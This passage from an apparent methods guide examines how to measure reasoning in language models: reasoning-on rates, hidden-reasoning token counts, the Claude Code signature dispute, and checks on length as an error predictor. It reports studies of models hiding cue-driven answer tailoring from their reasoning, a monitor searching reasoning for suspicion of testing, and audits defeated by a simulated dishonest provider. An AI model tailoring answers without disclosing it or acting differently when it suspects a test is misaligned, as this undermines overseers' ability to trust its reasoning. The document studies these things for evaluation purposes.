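Five annotators labelled a sample of 600 responses for explicit inference, and their labels matched GPT-5.5's judgements 98.8% of the time on average. About a third of the sample had no text before the answer, so it automatically counted as agreement, but the annotators also agreed with one another at a high rate on the rest. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the full set of responses as a check, found explicit inference slightly less often than GPT-5.5. The gap was largest on multiple-choice questions (40.7% against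 45.6%).

#### The same questions in different formats

Open-ended mathematics usually needs more calculation than a yes/no question about general knowledge, so the type of question and its subject could both explain the pattern. To separate them, the researchers took multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers and rewrote them both as yes/no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct and as open-ended questions without the options.

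With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B wrote explicit inference in 87.0% of responses to the original questions, 36.9% of responses to the yes/no versions and 90.1% of responses to the open-ended versions, although the underlying mathematics was the same. The question format therefore has a large effect on the rate. Proposing an answer, as the yes/no versions do, changed the rate much more than removing the options, as the open-ended versions do.

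The reasoning-on rate also depends on the subject of the questions. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer to every sociology question but wrote more than the answer for every abstract algebra question. A single reasoning-on rate for the whole benchmark would hide this difference, whichever definition of reasoning the evaluator used.

#### The cost of forbidding reasoning

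Lei and colleagues report that the strict instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by an average of about 15 points across the five models whose reasoning they could fully disable. The results for individual models look very different from this average.

| Model | Answer only, GSM8K | Change in accuracy | Answer only, MATH | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
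| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B almost completely ignored the instruction and lost almost no points. The other three models followed it to varying degrees and lost between 21 and 28 points on average over the two benchmarks. The 15-point average combines the two groups and describes none of the five models well. An evaluator who used the instruction to compare performance with and without reasoning would wrongly conclude that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B don't need to reason on these problems. The answer-only rate works here as a manipulation check, showing that the instruction failed in those two models.

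Lei and colleagues also started the model's response with the words "The answer is" and an open answer box. Average open-ended accuracy for four models was 32.8%, compared with 83.8% when the researchers only switched reasoning off. Some of the models reasoned anyway. Qwen3-235B wrote the calculation "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" inside the box. In another response, it answered yes, then compared the size of a giant crab with that of a mattress and corrected itself to no. The scoring counted only the first answer, so part of the drop comes from ignoring later corrections. This setup also differed in other ways, including its use of a newer version of DeepSeek's model.

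### What to divide by

Any count taken from reasoning text depends on how often there is text to search. Suppose an evaluator searches the reasoning in Opus 5's effort sweep for remarks that the situation looks like a test, and finds them in 36 runs at maximum effort. That is 5% of all 720 runs but 23% of the 157 runs with reasoning. The two percentages are related by a simple formula:

share of all runs = reasoning-on rate × share of runs with reasoning

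Suppose also that the remarks are about equally common in the reasoning at every setting where the model reasons:

| Effort | Runs with reasoning | Runs with a remark | Share of all runs | Share of runs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| High | 24 | 6 | 0.8% | 25% |
| Xhigh | 81 | 19 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Max | 157 | 36 | 5.0% | 23% |

The reasoning-on rate accounts for the whole sixfold rise in suspicion of being tested between high and max effort when the count is divided by all runs. Among runs with reasoning, suspicion is no more common at max effort than at high. The zero at low effort is especially misleading, because those runs had no reasoning in which a remark could have appeared.

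Dividing by all 720 runs shows how often a monitor would find such a remark in practice. Dividing by the 157 runs with reasoning is better for comparing what the reasoning contains at different settings. Neither percentage shows how often the model suspects a test. The other 563 runs have no reasoning to check, so the true share might be anywhere from 5% to 83%.

The 23% may also not hold for runs without reasoning, because the runs with reasoning aren't a random sample. The distilled R1 models, for example, usually leave the reasoning block empty on politically sensitive prompts, so a search of their reasoning would mostly miss those topics. Reporting the raw counts (36, 157 and 720) lets a reader calculate either percentage and see how many runs had no reasoning.

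#### Recording the influence of a cue

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice of denominator in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*. They tested whether 15 open-weight models mention in their reasoning that they have tailored an answer to the user. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue may be a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and may appear in the user's message or in a tool's output.

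One language model judged whether the answer took the side the user would prefer, without seeing the reasoning. It judged separately whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer, without seeing the answer. Merely mentioning the user's politics didn't count. The researchers then calculated three rates:

cue-following rate = answers that follow the cue / all responses with a cue

recorded share = cue-following answers whose reasoning states the intention / all cue-following answers

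unrecorded rate = cue-following rate × (1 − recorded share)

They call the second "verbalized commitment" and the third "unverbalized adoption." All three cover only cases where the answer took a stance and the same model had not committed firmly when it was given the scenario without a cue. In these cases, the model is less likely to have given the same answer anyway.

Two models can have the same unrecorded rate for different reasons. A model that follows the cue 20% of the time and records this in 10% of those cases has an unrecorded rate of 18%. So does a model that follows the cue 60% of the time and records this in 70% of those cases. Gema and colleagues found something like the first pattern in the OLMo models when the cue came from a tool. The models' unrecorded rate was low mainly because they seldom followed the cue.

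In both GPT-OSS models, raising the effort setting increased the recorded share under every combination of cue location and form. The unrecorded rate fell at each step from low to high. In GPT-OSS-120B, going from medium to high lowered it by 5 to 12 percentage points. An evaluator who compared a low-effort test of one model with a high-effort test of another could therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in openness.

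The effect isn't universal. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between high and max effort, and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, showed a clear fall in only one of four conditions. But neither model was tested at low effort, so both may have been past the point where more effort makes a difference.

Longer reasoning could raise the recorded share simply by giving the model more room to state its intention. Suppose every 100 tokens of reasoning has an independent 5% chance of containing the statement. Then 200 tokens would contain it about 10% of the time and 2,000 tokens about 64% of the time, with no change in the model's tendency to state its intention. Comparing reasoning of similar length at different effort settings would help separate the two explanations. The effort setting is a poor substitute for measured length, since it hardly changed how much the GPT-OSS models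 wrote on simple arithmetic.

The recorded share also depends on where the cue appears. For all 15 models, the share was higher when the cue was in the user's message than when a tool returned the same text, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The choice of judge matters too. The share was higher for every model when a second language model judged with the same instructions. These differences are large enough that a recorded share from one test can't serve as a general measure of how openly a model reasons.

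## Measuring reasoning that the provider hides

An evaluator can search a model's reasoning for a stated intention only if the provider returns it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally return a summary or nothing. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for withholding the full text. Releasing it would help competitors train similar models and make safety mechanisms easier to attack, and it might expose private information.

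When a provider hides the reasoning, evaluators can measure only the summary, the billed token count, the response time and, for Claude models, an encrypted copy of the reasoning. All four tend to grow with reasoning length, but they can also change when the reasoning doesn't.

### Summaries

At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original text. A summary's length therefore depends on the summariser as well as on the reasoning. If the reasoning doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and the summary grew from 300 tokens to 350, an evaluator counting the visible text would record a rise of only 17%. *Building with extended thinking*, an earlier version of Anthropic's guide, warns that the company's summarisation method may change. Summaries could then get shorter while the reasoning stayed the same.

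Counting reasoning blocks can also give the wrong total. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, and these arrive as reasoning blocks. By default, the blocks are empty whether they hold updates or actual reasoning, so an evaluator can't tell them apart. Anthropic offers a display setting, still in beta, that returns text only for the updates. The count can miss reasoning too, because blocks that Anthropic withholds for safety reasons are labeled `redacted_thinking` instead.

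Asking the model to repeat its hidden reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable way to measure that reasoning. Several recent Claude models may refuse the request, and an evaluator who overlooks the stop reason might count the refusal as a wrong answer.

### Billed token counts

The reasoning-token count is the best of the four because it covers the full reasoning rather than the summary, but some services leave it out. A developer's forum post, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, shows a record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 are presumably reasoning tokens, though the record doesn't label them. Another Google service reported reasoning tokens separately for the same model.

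A reported token count can also conflict with the stop reason. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) ran most of its models with reasoning off or at a minimum and used the returned token counts as one check on those settings. In arithmetic, 892 replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped at the length limit, with reported output counts between 3 and 4,408 tokens. Three tokens can't fill the limit, so the model may have done hidden reasoning. The researchers couldn't rule this out and excluded the affected results from their main findings.

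Token counts from different models aren't directly comparable, because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another averages three, 12,000 characters of reasoning count as 3,000 tokens for one model and 4,000 for the other. Even with one tokenizer, the same text can have several possible counts, since "unhappy" might be a single token or "un" followed by "happy". Some counts are also rounded, such as o3-mini's, which come in multiples of 64. This hardly matters at 10,000 tokens, but it means 70 and 90 tokens are reported as the same number.

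#### Can an outsider check the count?

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could inflate a bill. It could report more tokens than the model generated, or pad the hidden reasoning with irrelevant text. With padding, the token count would be accurate but would no longer measure reasoning.

Researchers have proposed three audits:

- *CoIn* (2025) makes the provider commit to its hidden reasoning in a hash tree, which would reveal any later change. An outside auditor then checks whether sampled blocks fit the rest of the reasoning and the answer. In the original tests, CoIn detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.
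- PALACE, which *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduced, predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The auditor compares the reported count with the prediction.
- A statistical test by Velasco and colleagues applies when the reasoning text is visible but the token count is uncertain. It looks for reported counts that are too high across many requests.

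Hoque and colleagues played the part of a dishonest provider and defeated all three.

| Audit | What the dishonest provider does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Appends copies of the real reasoning | Count inflated by 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | Adds misleading examples to the predictor's training data, then uses a trigger phrase | Predicted count raised by 247% on average |
| Statistical test | Overstates some requests and slightly understates the rest | Total inflated by 51% |

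In the third attack, the provider overstated the token count of every tenth request by 10,000 and understated each of the other nine by 41. This gave the provider a net gain of 9,631 tokens per ten requests, and the small understatements kept the test from raising an alarm.

These results don't show that any real provider overstates its counts. For an evaluator who trusts the provider, the attacks on PALACE are the most useful, because they show that an answer is a poor guide to the length of the reasoning behind it. With the hidden reasoning unchanged, adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised PALACE's prediction by 82 tokens on average, and rewriting the answer in a longer style raised it by 30%.

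Hoque and colleagues suggest secure hardware that counts tokens and signs a receipt. This would verify the token count when the reasoning is visible, but if the reasoning is hidden, a provider could still feed padded reasoning into the hardware. Preventing that would require proof that the model generated those tokens, or a trusted third party that reruns the request. They discuss these as possible defences but haven't built them.

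### Signatures and response time

Each Claude reasoning block has a signature, a string that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The user's software sends the signature back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Longer text normally produces a longer encrypted copy, so signature length should increase with reasoning length. Anthropic states that the signature is identical whether or not the response includes a summary of the reasoning.

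The weakness is that Anthropic never meant the signature to be a measurement. Anthropic tells programmers not to interpret or parse it, and a change in format could alter its length. Signatures have been much longer since Claude 4, for example, so comparing them with older models' signatures would exaggerate any increase in reasoning.

Response time depends on output speed as well as length. Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* lists a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that raises output speed by up to 2.5 times. At 50 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens of reasoning take two minutes, but at 125 tokens a second they take 48 seconds. The wait before the answer begins is no better as a measure, because omitting the summary shortens it without shortening the reasoning.

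### The Claude Code dispute

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code relied on signatures to argue that Claude had started to reason less. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 sessions from January 30 to April 1. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the analysis from the user's own logs. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD, posted a complaint on GitHub with matching figures. The users said that Claude now edited files without reading them, stopped early and asked for permission unnecessarily.

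Claude Code had stopped showing reasoning text in March, so the users couldn't simply count it. But 7,146 earlier blocks contained both text and a signature, and the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The users therefore estimated text length from signature length:

| Period | Reasoning text in the logs | Estimated median per block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | Visible | 2,200 characters | |
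| Late February | Visible | 720 characters | −67% |
| March 1 to 5 | Almost all visible | 560 characters | −75% |
| From March 12 | Hidden | 600 characters | −73% |

#### Anthropic's two responses

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning text changed only the display, but that two other changes did affect reasoning. Claude Code had made adaptive reasoning the default on February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched, and had lowered the default effort to medium on March 3.

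The users' median estimate was 560 characters just before the text disappeared and 600 afterwards, which supports Cherny's claim about the display. He also suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs. That doesn't answer the main claim, because the users had measured signatures and most of the fall happened while the text was still visible.

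Another user then sent Cherny five faulty sessions. All five had run at high effort, so the lower default hadn't caused the faults. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, it had not reasoned at all, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive reasoning giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning adaptive reasoning off. The user reported similarly poor results with it off, although someone else reported a huge improvement.

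The five sessions were selected for their faults, so they can't show how common the problem was, but they do show that the signature method omits turns without reasoning. Such a turn has no reasoning block and therefore no signature, so it isn't counted in the median, and the users' estimate could have missed the worst turns.

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes:

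- On March 4 (a day later than Cherny's date), it lowered the default effort from high to medium, because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to be brief reduced the quality of its code. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

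At first, the company couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use or evaluations. The day after this account, Fortune (2026) reported that users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. In the account, the company confirmed that Claude Code had become worse, but it didn't list adaptive reasoning among the causes or explain what had become of Cherny's suspicion.

Only the effort change could have caused the decline that users reported on March 8, because the bug affected just the last week of their logs and the instruction to be brief came after the logs ended. Signature length would probably not have revealed the bug, because deleting old reasoning doesn't necessarily make new reasoning shorter.

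#### Was the logged text the full reasoning?

According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for May 22, 2025, Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning by default and encrypt the full reasoning in the signature. The correlation of 0.971 is therefore between the size of the encrypted reasoning and the length of the summary.

Many of the logged blocks may still have been close to complete. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Did I catch Claude cheating* says that Anthropic summarises only what comes after roughly the first 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters of English. The median block was shorter than that in every period except the baseline. Anthropic's own guide says only that the first few lines were more detailed on these models.

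The distinction supports the users' account of the February fall. If the estimates came from signatures, as the analysis indicates, a change in the summariser can't explain the fall, because the signature encrypts the reasoning and not the summary.

However, the correlation doesn't establish how large the fall was. The published figures imply that the users estimated text length by dividing signature length by about 2.65. If every signature instead had 500 fixed characters plus two for each character of text, the correlation would be 1. But a fall in text from 2,000 characters to 500 would shorten the signature from 4,500 to 1,500, so the users' method would give a drop of 67% when the true drop was 75%.

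#### What the signatures established

The logs are good evidence that typical reasoning blocks became much shorter during February. The lower effort default can't be the reason, because Opus 4.6 launched at high effort and Anthropic didn't lower the default until March. Adaptive reasoning is a plausible cause, since it began when the blocks got shorter. But it arrived with Opus 4.6, so some of the drop may be due to differences between that model and whichever model wrote the earlier blocks.

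Shorter blocks also don't necessarily mean less reasoning. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 can reason between tool calls only when it is in adaptive mode. If Claude Code previously put all its reasoning before the first tool call, the change could have split one block of 2,200 characters into three of about 730. The median would fall by 67% while the total stayed the same. Adding up the blocks in each turn would show whether this happened, but the users reported only the median per block.

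Their workload also changed. The published percentages imply about 1,200 file edits between January 30 and February 12, and about 14,400 between February 13 and March 7. benvanik describes running at most three simultaneous sessions in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The increase in sessions came too late to explain the February fall, but it makes comparisons between February and March unreliable.

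The baseline was unstable even before adaptive reasoning became the default. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the week of January 26 and 6.3 the following week. The number then fell to 2.8 by the week of February 16. The later decline fits the users' account, but the earlier one suggests that the kind of work was already changing.

The users' claim that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times has little support. They found that the highest hourly median signature length was 8.8 times the lowest after the reasoning text disappeared, compared with 2.6 times before. But the two highest medians came from just 13 blocks at 1 a.m. and 50 blocks at 6 a.m. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6.

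The signatures also show little effect from the effort change, the one fault that Anthropic dates to the week the complaints began. The median barely moved between early March and the weeks after March 12. Medium effort may have mainly shortened the very long reasoning that had made the program seem frozen, which would hardly change the median. It may also have made Claude skip reasoning more often, which would leave no signature to measure. So the users were right that Claude Code got worse in March, but their estimate of reasoning length doesn't explain why.

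The users had asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens even when it hid the text. Anthropic's API now does this for each response. With that count, the users could have added up the reasoning tokens in each turn and included the turns that had none, though they would still have had to trust Anthropic's numbers.

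## How to test the signal before relying on it

An accurate token count can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The checks below catch most of the errors described so far. Their order matters because an early fault, such as a setting that never took effect, makes every later result meaningless.

### Decide what the count has to show

An evaluator should first write down, in one sentence, what they plan to infer from the signal. This keeps them from broadening the claim after they see the results, and it helps them decide how much evidence the claim needs.

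Estimating cost requires the least testing, because the estimate doesn't depend on why the model wrote so much. Typical questions, the real system's settings and enough runs to average out a few very long ones are sufficient. Cut-off runs don't distort the estimate if the real system has the same token limit, because the provider bills them at their cut-off length. The comparison still has to match the decision, so someone deciding whether to switch reasoning on needs to compare the same models with it on and off. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switching reasoning on in two Qwen3 models multiplied their average token use by 4.5, from 1,405 to 6,324. Comparing all the study's reasoning models with all the others gave a factor of 6.6, because its Olmo models are wordy and its Gemma models are terse.

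To use length as a confidence score for single answers, evaluators need evidence that longer responses are wrong more often on the kinds of questions they will score. If they will use the score to choose between several answers to one question, the evidence has to come from repeated runs of the same question. If they turn length into a probability, it has to match the error rate on new questions. For example, if they give answers with over 10,000 tokens of reasoning a 40% chance of being wrong, about 40% of those answers should be wrong.

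A claim about a model's disposition, for example that a new version makes less effort or avoids a topic, needs the most evidence. The pattern should persist when the evaluator changes the wording, language and settings but keeps the task the same. Evidence other than the token count, such as skipped steps in the work, should also support the claim. In Won and colleagues' test, translating the prompts almost quadrupled Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning-on rate, so two evaluators working in different languages could have drawn opposite conclusions about the model's willingness to reason.

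### Fix the threshold before looking at the results

An evaluator who chooses the threshold afterwards can try several and keep one that the signal passes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* put 16 predictions in writing before running the analyses that would test them. Eleven held, four failed and one held in part. One of the failures was the prediction that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and errors, since the average AUROCs on MATH-500 were nearly the same with and without it. (Length here means the whole output, so the study can measure it with reasoning off.)

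The failure is less clear than these averages suggest. Two of the four models that didn't reason were Qwen3 models that the study also ran with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.868 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The prediction didn't specify which comparison to use or how large the difference had to be, so a reader can't tell whether these small gains should count. Predictions with a numerical threshold avoided this problem. For example, one about a different measure failed because the result was 0.624 and the threshold was 0.625.

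The threshold should also account for the uncertainty of the estimate. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested whether agreement among a few answers can show which GPQA-Diamond questions would benefit from a majority vote. Bahuguna did exploratory analysis on 47 questions, recorded the thresholds in a public code repository, and then ran the test on the other 151. One prediction was that this method would capture no more than 10% of the possible gain. The estimate for one model was 0.8%, which counted as a pass, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −89% to 68%. Bahuguna later acknowledged that the pass established less than it seemed to. Requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 10% would have prevented the pass.

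### Check the settings and the scorer

Bahuguna also tried to compare a hosted model with reasoning on and off. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. A manipulation check on the reasoning-on rate and average length would reveal this, just as the rate revealed the lack of reasoning at low and medium effort in Won and colleagues' sweep.

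The log should also record whether the scorer could read each answer. In 7.0% of its GPQA-Diamond runs, Gemma-3-12B gave an answer that wasn't one of the options, usually a value it had calculated, and the study counted these runs as wrong. Unreadable answers tended to be longer, especially from the Gemma models, so length looked like a better predictor of errors than it was. Reading a few dozen of the longest wrong answers is a quick way to find this problem.

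### Report truncation for each model and dataset

The next table gives the truncation rates from the same study, which had a 32,768-token limit. The last column is the number of cut-off runs on AIME divided by the number of wrong answers there. This ratio is an upper bound on the share of errors that came from cut-off runs, because some of those runs still contained an answer, which may have been right.

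| Model | Cut off, MATH-500 | Cut off, AIME | Share of AIME errors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.6% | 9.2% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.9% | 6.8% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.4% | 7.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.3% | 4.6% | 6% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.6% | 11.4% | 39% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.3% | 10.3% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.1% | 0.6% | Under 1% |
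| Gemma-3-27B | 0.1% | 0.3% | Under 1% |

(The study's text puts the lowest AIME rate among reasoning models at 6.8%, but in its table that is the rate for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the lowest rate is 7.9%.)

On MATH-500, truncation can't explain the high AUROCs. Cut-off runs were at most 13% of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning on, and removing them would lower its AUROC only from 0.87 to about 0.85. On AIME, truncation could raise some models' AUROCs much more. Even if length were unrelated to correctness among finished runs, marking the cut-off runs wrong could give Olmo-3-Think-32B an AUROC of up to 0.73, while Gemma-3-27B would stay at 0.50. The study doesn't report AUROCs for length with the cut-off runs removed, so the size of this effect on AIME is unknown.

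A higher limit settles the question, but it is better to continue each cut-off run from its saved text, or to rerun everything, than to rerun only the cut-off runs. If the model samples its tokens at random, rerunning only those runs gives them a second chance that the others don't get, and the second attempt may happen to be short.

A token limit can leave almost no variation in response length to study. In one test in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's valid responses reached the 256-token limit.

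### Compare runs of the same problem

To keep differences in difficulty between problems from affecting the AUROC, the evaluator runs each problem several times, calculates an AUROC for each problem that has both right and wrong answers, and averages these AUROCs.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, did this with the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, running each problem 16 times and leaving out cut-off runs so that truncation could not affect the result. The average AUROC of length was 0.715 on problems from MATH-500 and 0.636 on problems from GSM8K, which means wrong runs tended to be longer than right runs of the same problem. But the 0.715 is imprecise, because only 31 of the 200 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong finished answers. The study also used one of the two models in *ShorterBetter*, so it supports that result without extending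 it to other models.

Other confidence signals often fail this check. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of how strongly a model favours particular next tokens. In all five models, every measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured how strongly a model preferred its chosen option letter to the next-best letter. In the pooled data, a very strong preference was 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than among wrong ones. When right and wrong answers to the same problem were compared, it was 1.4 points less common among the right ones, a difference well within the noise.

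### Compare responses of equal length

*U-Space* sorted responses into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524. This drop was inevitable, because length can't separate right answers from wrong ones when every response in a group has nearly the same length. Wider groups preserve more of the signal. *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating language models, used only four groups, and the AUROC of length fell from 0.663 to 0.560.

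The equal-length comparison tests whether other signals are only measuring length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the number of hedging expressions in a response predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807. After the part of the count that length explains was removed, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than chance. This makes it less likely that the words Devic and colleagues counted measured doubt independently of length.

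A score can also depend on length without counting anything. DeepConf, a method for discarding unpromising runs, averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A longer response has more windows, so its lowest average tends to be lower. Mallappa found that when the effect of length was removed, DeepConf's AUROC within problems fell from 0.585 to 0.486 on MATH-500 and from 0.625 to 0.520 on GSM8K. Both results are close to 0.5, which is chance, so DeepConf provided no clear information about errors beyond what length provides.

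Some signals pass this test. *U-Space* proposes a score that combines average next-token uncertainty with a reading of the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. The score's AUROC fell only from 0.711 to 0.693 when measured within the length groups.

### Lengthen the reasoning without changing the answer

Long and short responses differ in more than length, so sorting responses by length can't show what length itself does to a score. *U-Space* therefore changed the length directly. The researchers asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning block. They then filled the block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on) and followed it with the same answer. At each length, they checked that the model would still have given this answer.

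The question, the answer and its correctness all stayed the same, and the counting contained no relevant information. A good confidence score should therefore have stayed about the same too. Several didn't:

| Type of score | What happened as the counting got longer |
|---|---|
| Totals over all tokens | Rose steadily |
| Averages over all tokens, including DeepConf's | Moved towards the value for the counting text |
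| Probability of the first generated token | Hardly changed |
| Hidden state at the end of the reasoning | Changed modestly, then levelled off |

Suppose a 100-token response has an average uncertainty of 0.5 per token, for a total of 50. If someone adds 900 tokens of counting with an uncertainty of 0.01 each, the total rises to 59 while the average falls to 0.059. The model would seem less sure by the total and much surer by the average, although the answer is the same.

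The table omits reasoning length because the researchers set it themselves. They varied it from zero to 20,000 tokens and the answer didn't change, so anything that adds text can make a model look unsure to an evaluator who relies on length. This doesn't show that longer reasoning is uninformative when the model writes it unprompted. Models rarely count as filler unless told to, and the questions were so easy that there was little doubt to detect.

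An evaluator without access to the model's internals can run a rougher version by asking for brief reasoning in one condition and detailed reasoning in another. If length doubles and accuracy stays the same, a threshold of 10,000 tokens doesn't mean the same thing in both conditions. The AUROC may not show this, because doubling every length leaves the order of the runs unchanged.

### Try another benchmark

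In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500, but these fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on four other benchmarks, to about 0.71 to 0.78. Gemma-3-27B went from the highest AUROC to the lowest. A model's result on one benchmark was therefore a poor guide to how well length would work for it on others, or even to whether length would work better for it than for another model.

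The average loss hides a large difference between the two competition mathematics benchmarks (AIME and AMC) and the two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Length reached an AUROC of up to 0.965 on AMC, but ranged from 0.521 to 0.798 on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The loss may be due more to length being a weaker signal on multiple-choice tests than to the benchmarks being new. An evaluator who moved from MATH-500 to AMC alone could easily have missed this weakness.

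Guessing explains part of the weakness. If a model guesses on some questions, its lucky guesses look just like its unlucky ones, so no signal from its output can separate them. The study calculates an upper limit for the AUROC from the model's accuracy, a, and the chance of guessing correctly, c:

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

K is the share of questions to which the model knows the answer. The first term covers right answers that come from knowledge, which a perfect signal would always rank correctly. The second covers lucky guesses, which it would rank correctly half the time. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the readable GPQA-Diamond answers right, with four options per question. This gives a K of 0.18 and a limit of about 0.735, so an AUROC of 0.65, which looks mediocre on its own, would be fairly close to the best possible. The formula makes the simplifying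 assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random.

Thresholds transfer between benchmarks even less well than AUROCs do. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. A threshold of 10,000 tokens would therefore pick out unusually long responses on MATH-500 but ordinary ones on AIME.

This check is still necessary with better access to the model. *U-Space* tested small classifiers trained on 256 labelled responses to predict errors from the model's hidden states. Their average AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on, but 0.60 to 0.69 on others.

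### Compare length with simpler predictors

A length signal that passes every check may still be unnecessary. The evaluator might get the same information from a question's published difficulty level, its subject or the length of the prompt, all of which are available before the model runs. If several answers to each question already exist, their agreement is another alternative. On MATH-500 with reasoning on, agreement among eight answers predicted Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.868 for length. However, length needs only one run, so it could be the better choice when runs are expensive.

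Length should be the baseline for anything more complicated, including the deep-thinking ratio and other measures that need a model's hidden states. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), which tests models that read images, answer length separated questions with image-related uncertainty from clean ones at an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma 4 12B. Semantic entropy, which requires sampling several answers and comparing their meanings, reached only 0.77. To see whether a new score adds anything, one can predict correctness from length alone and then from length and the score together. *UMAS* did this with a regression that also included the probability of the response, and its score raised the AUROC by about 0.04.

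A higher AUROC is useful only if it improves a decision. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways to weight answers in a majority vote, one of them based on length. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none was significantly better than counting every answer equally. The weighted and unweighted votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. Mallappa also found no consistent gain from removing low-scoring runs before a vote, whether runs were scored by length or confidence.

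### A worked evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to decide which of a model's answers a person should check, and plans to treat longer reasoning as a sign that an answer is more likely to be wrong. The evaluator decides in advance to rely on length only if its AUROC is at least 0.70 on two benchmarks, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 0.60. These figures must be calculated after cut-off runs have had room to finish. All the numbers here are invented.

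The first benchmark has 100 competition mathematics problems. The model attempts each one ten times with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and the log begins like this:

| Problem | Run | Reasoning tokens | Stop reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2,840 | `end_turn` | Right |
| 12 | 2 | 3,310 | `end_turn` | Right |
| 57 | 1 | 9,120 | `end_turn` | Wrong |
| 57 | 2 | 16,000 | `max_tokens` | Wrong |

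All 1,000 runs contain reasoning, so the reasoning setting took effect. The harness marked 700 runs right and 300 wrong, and reasoning length separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. An evaluator who ran no further checks would report a strong signal.

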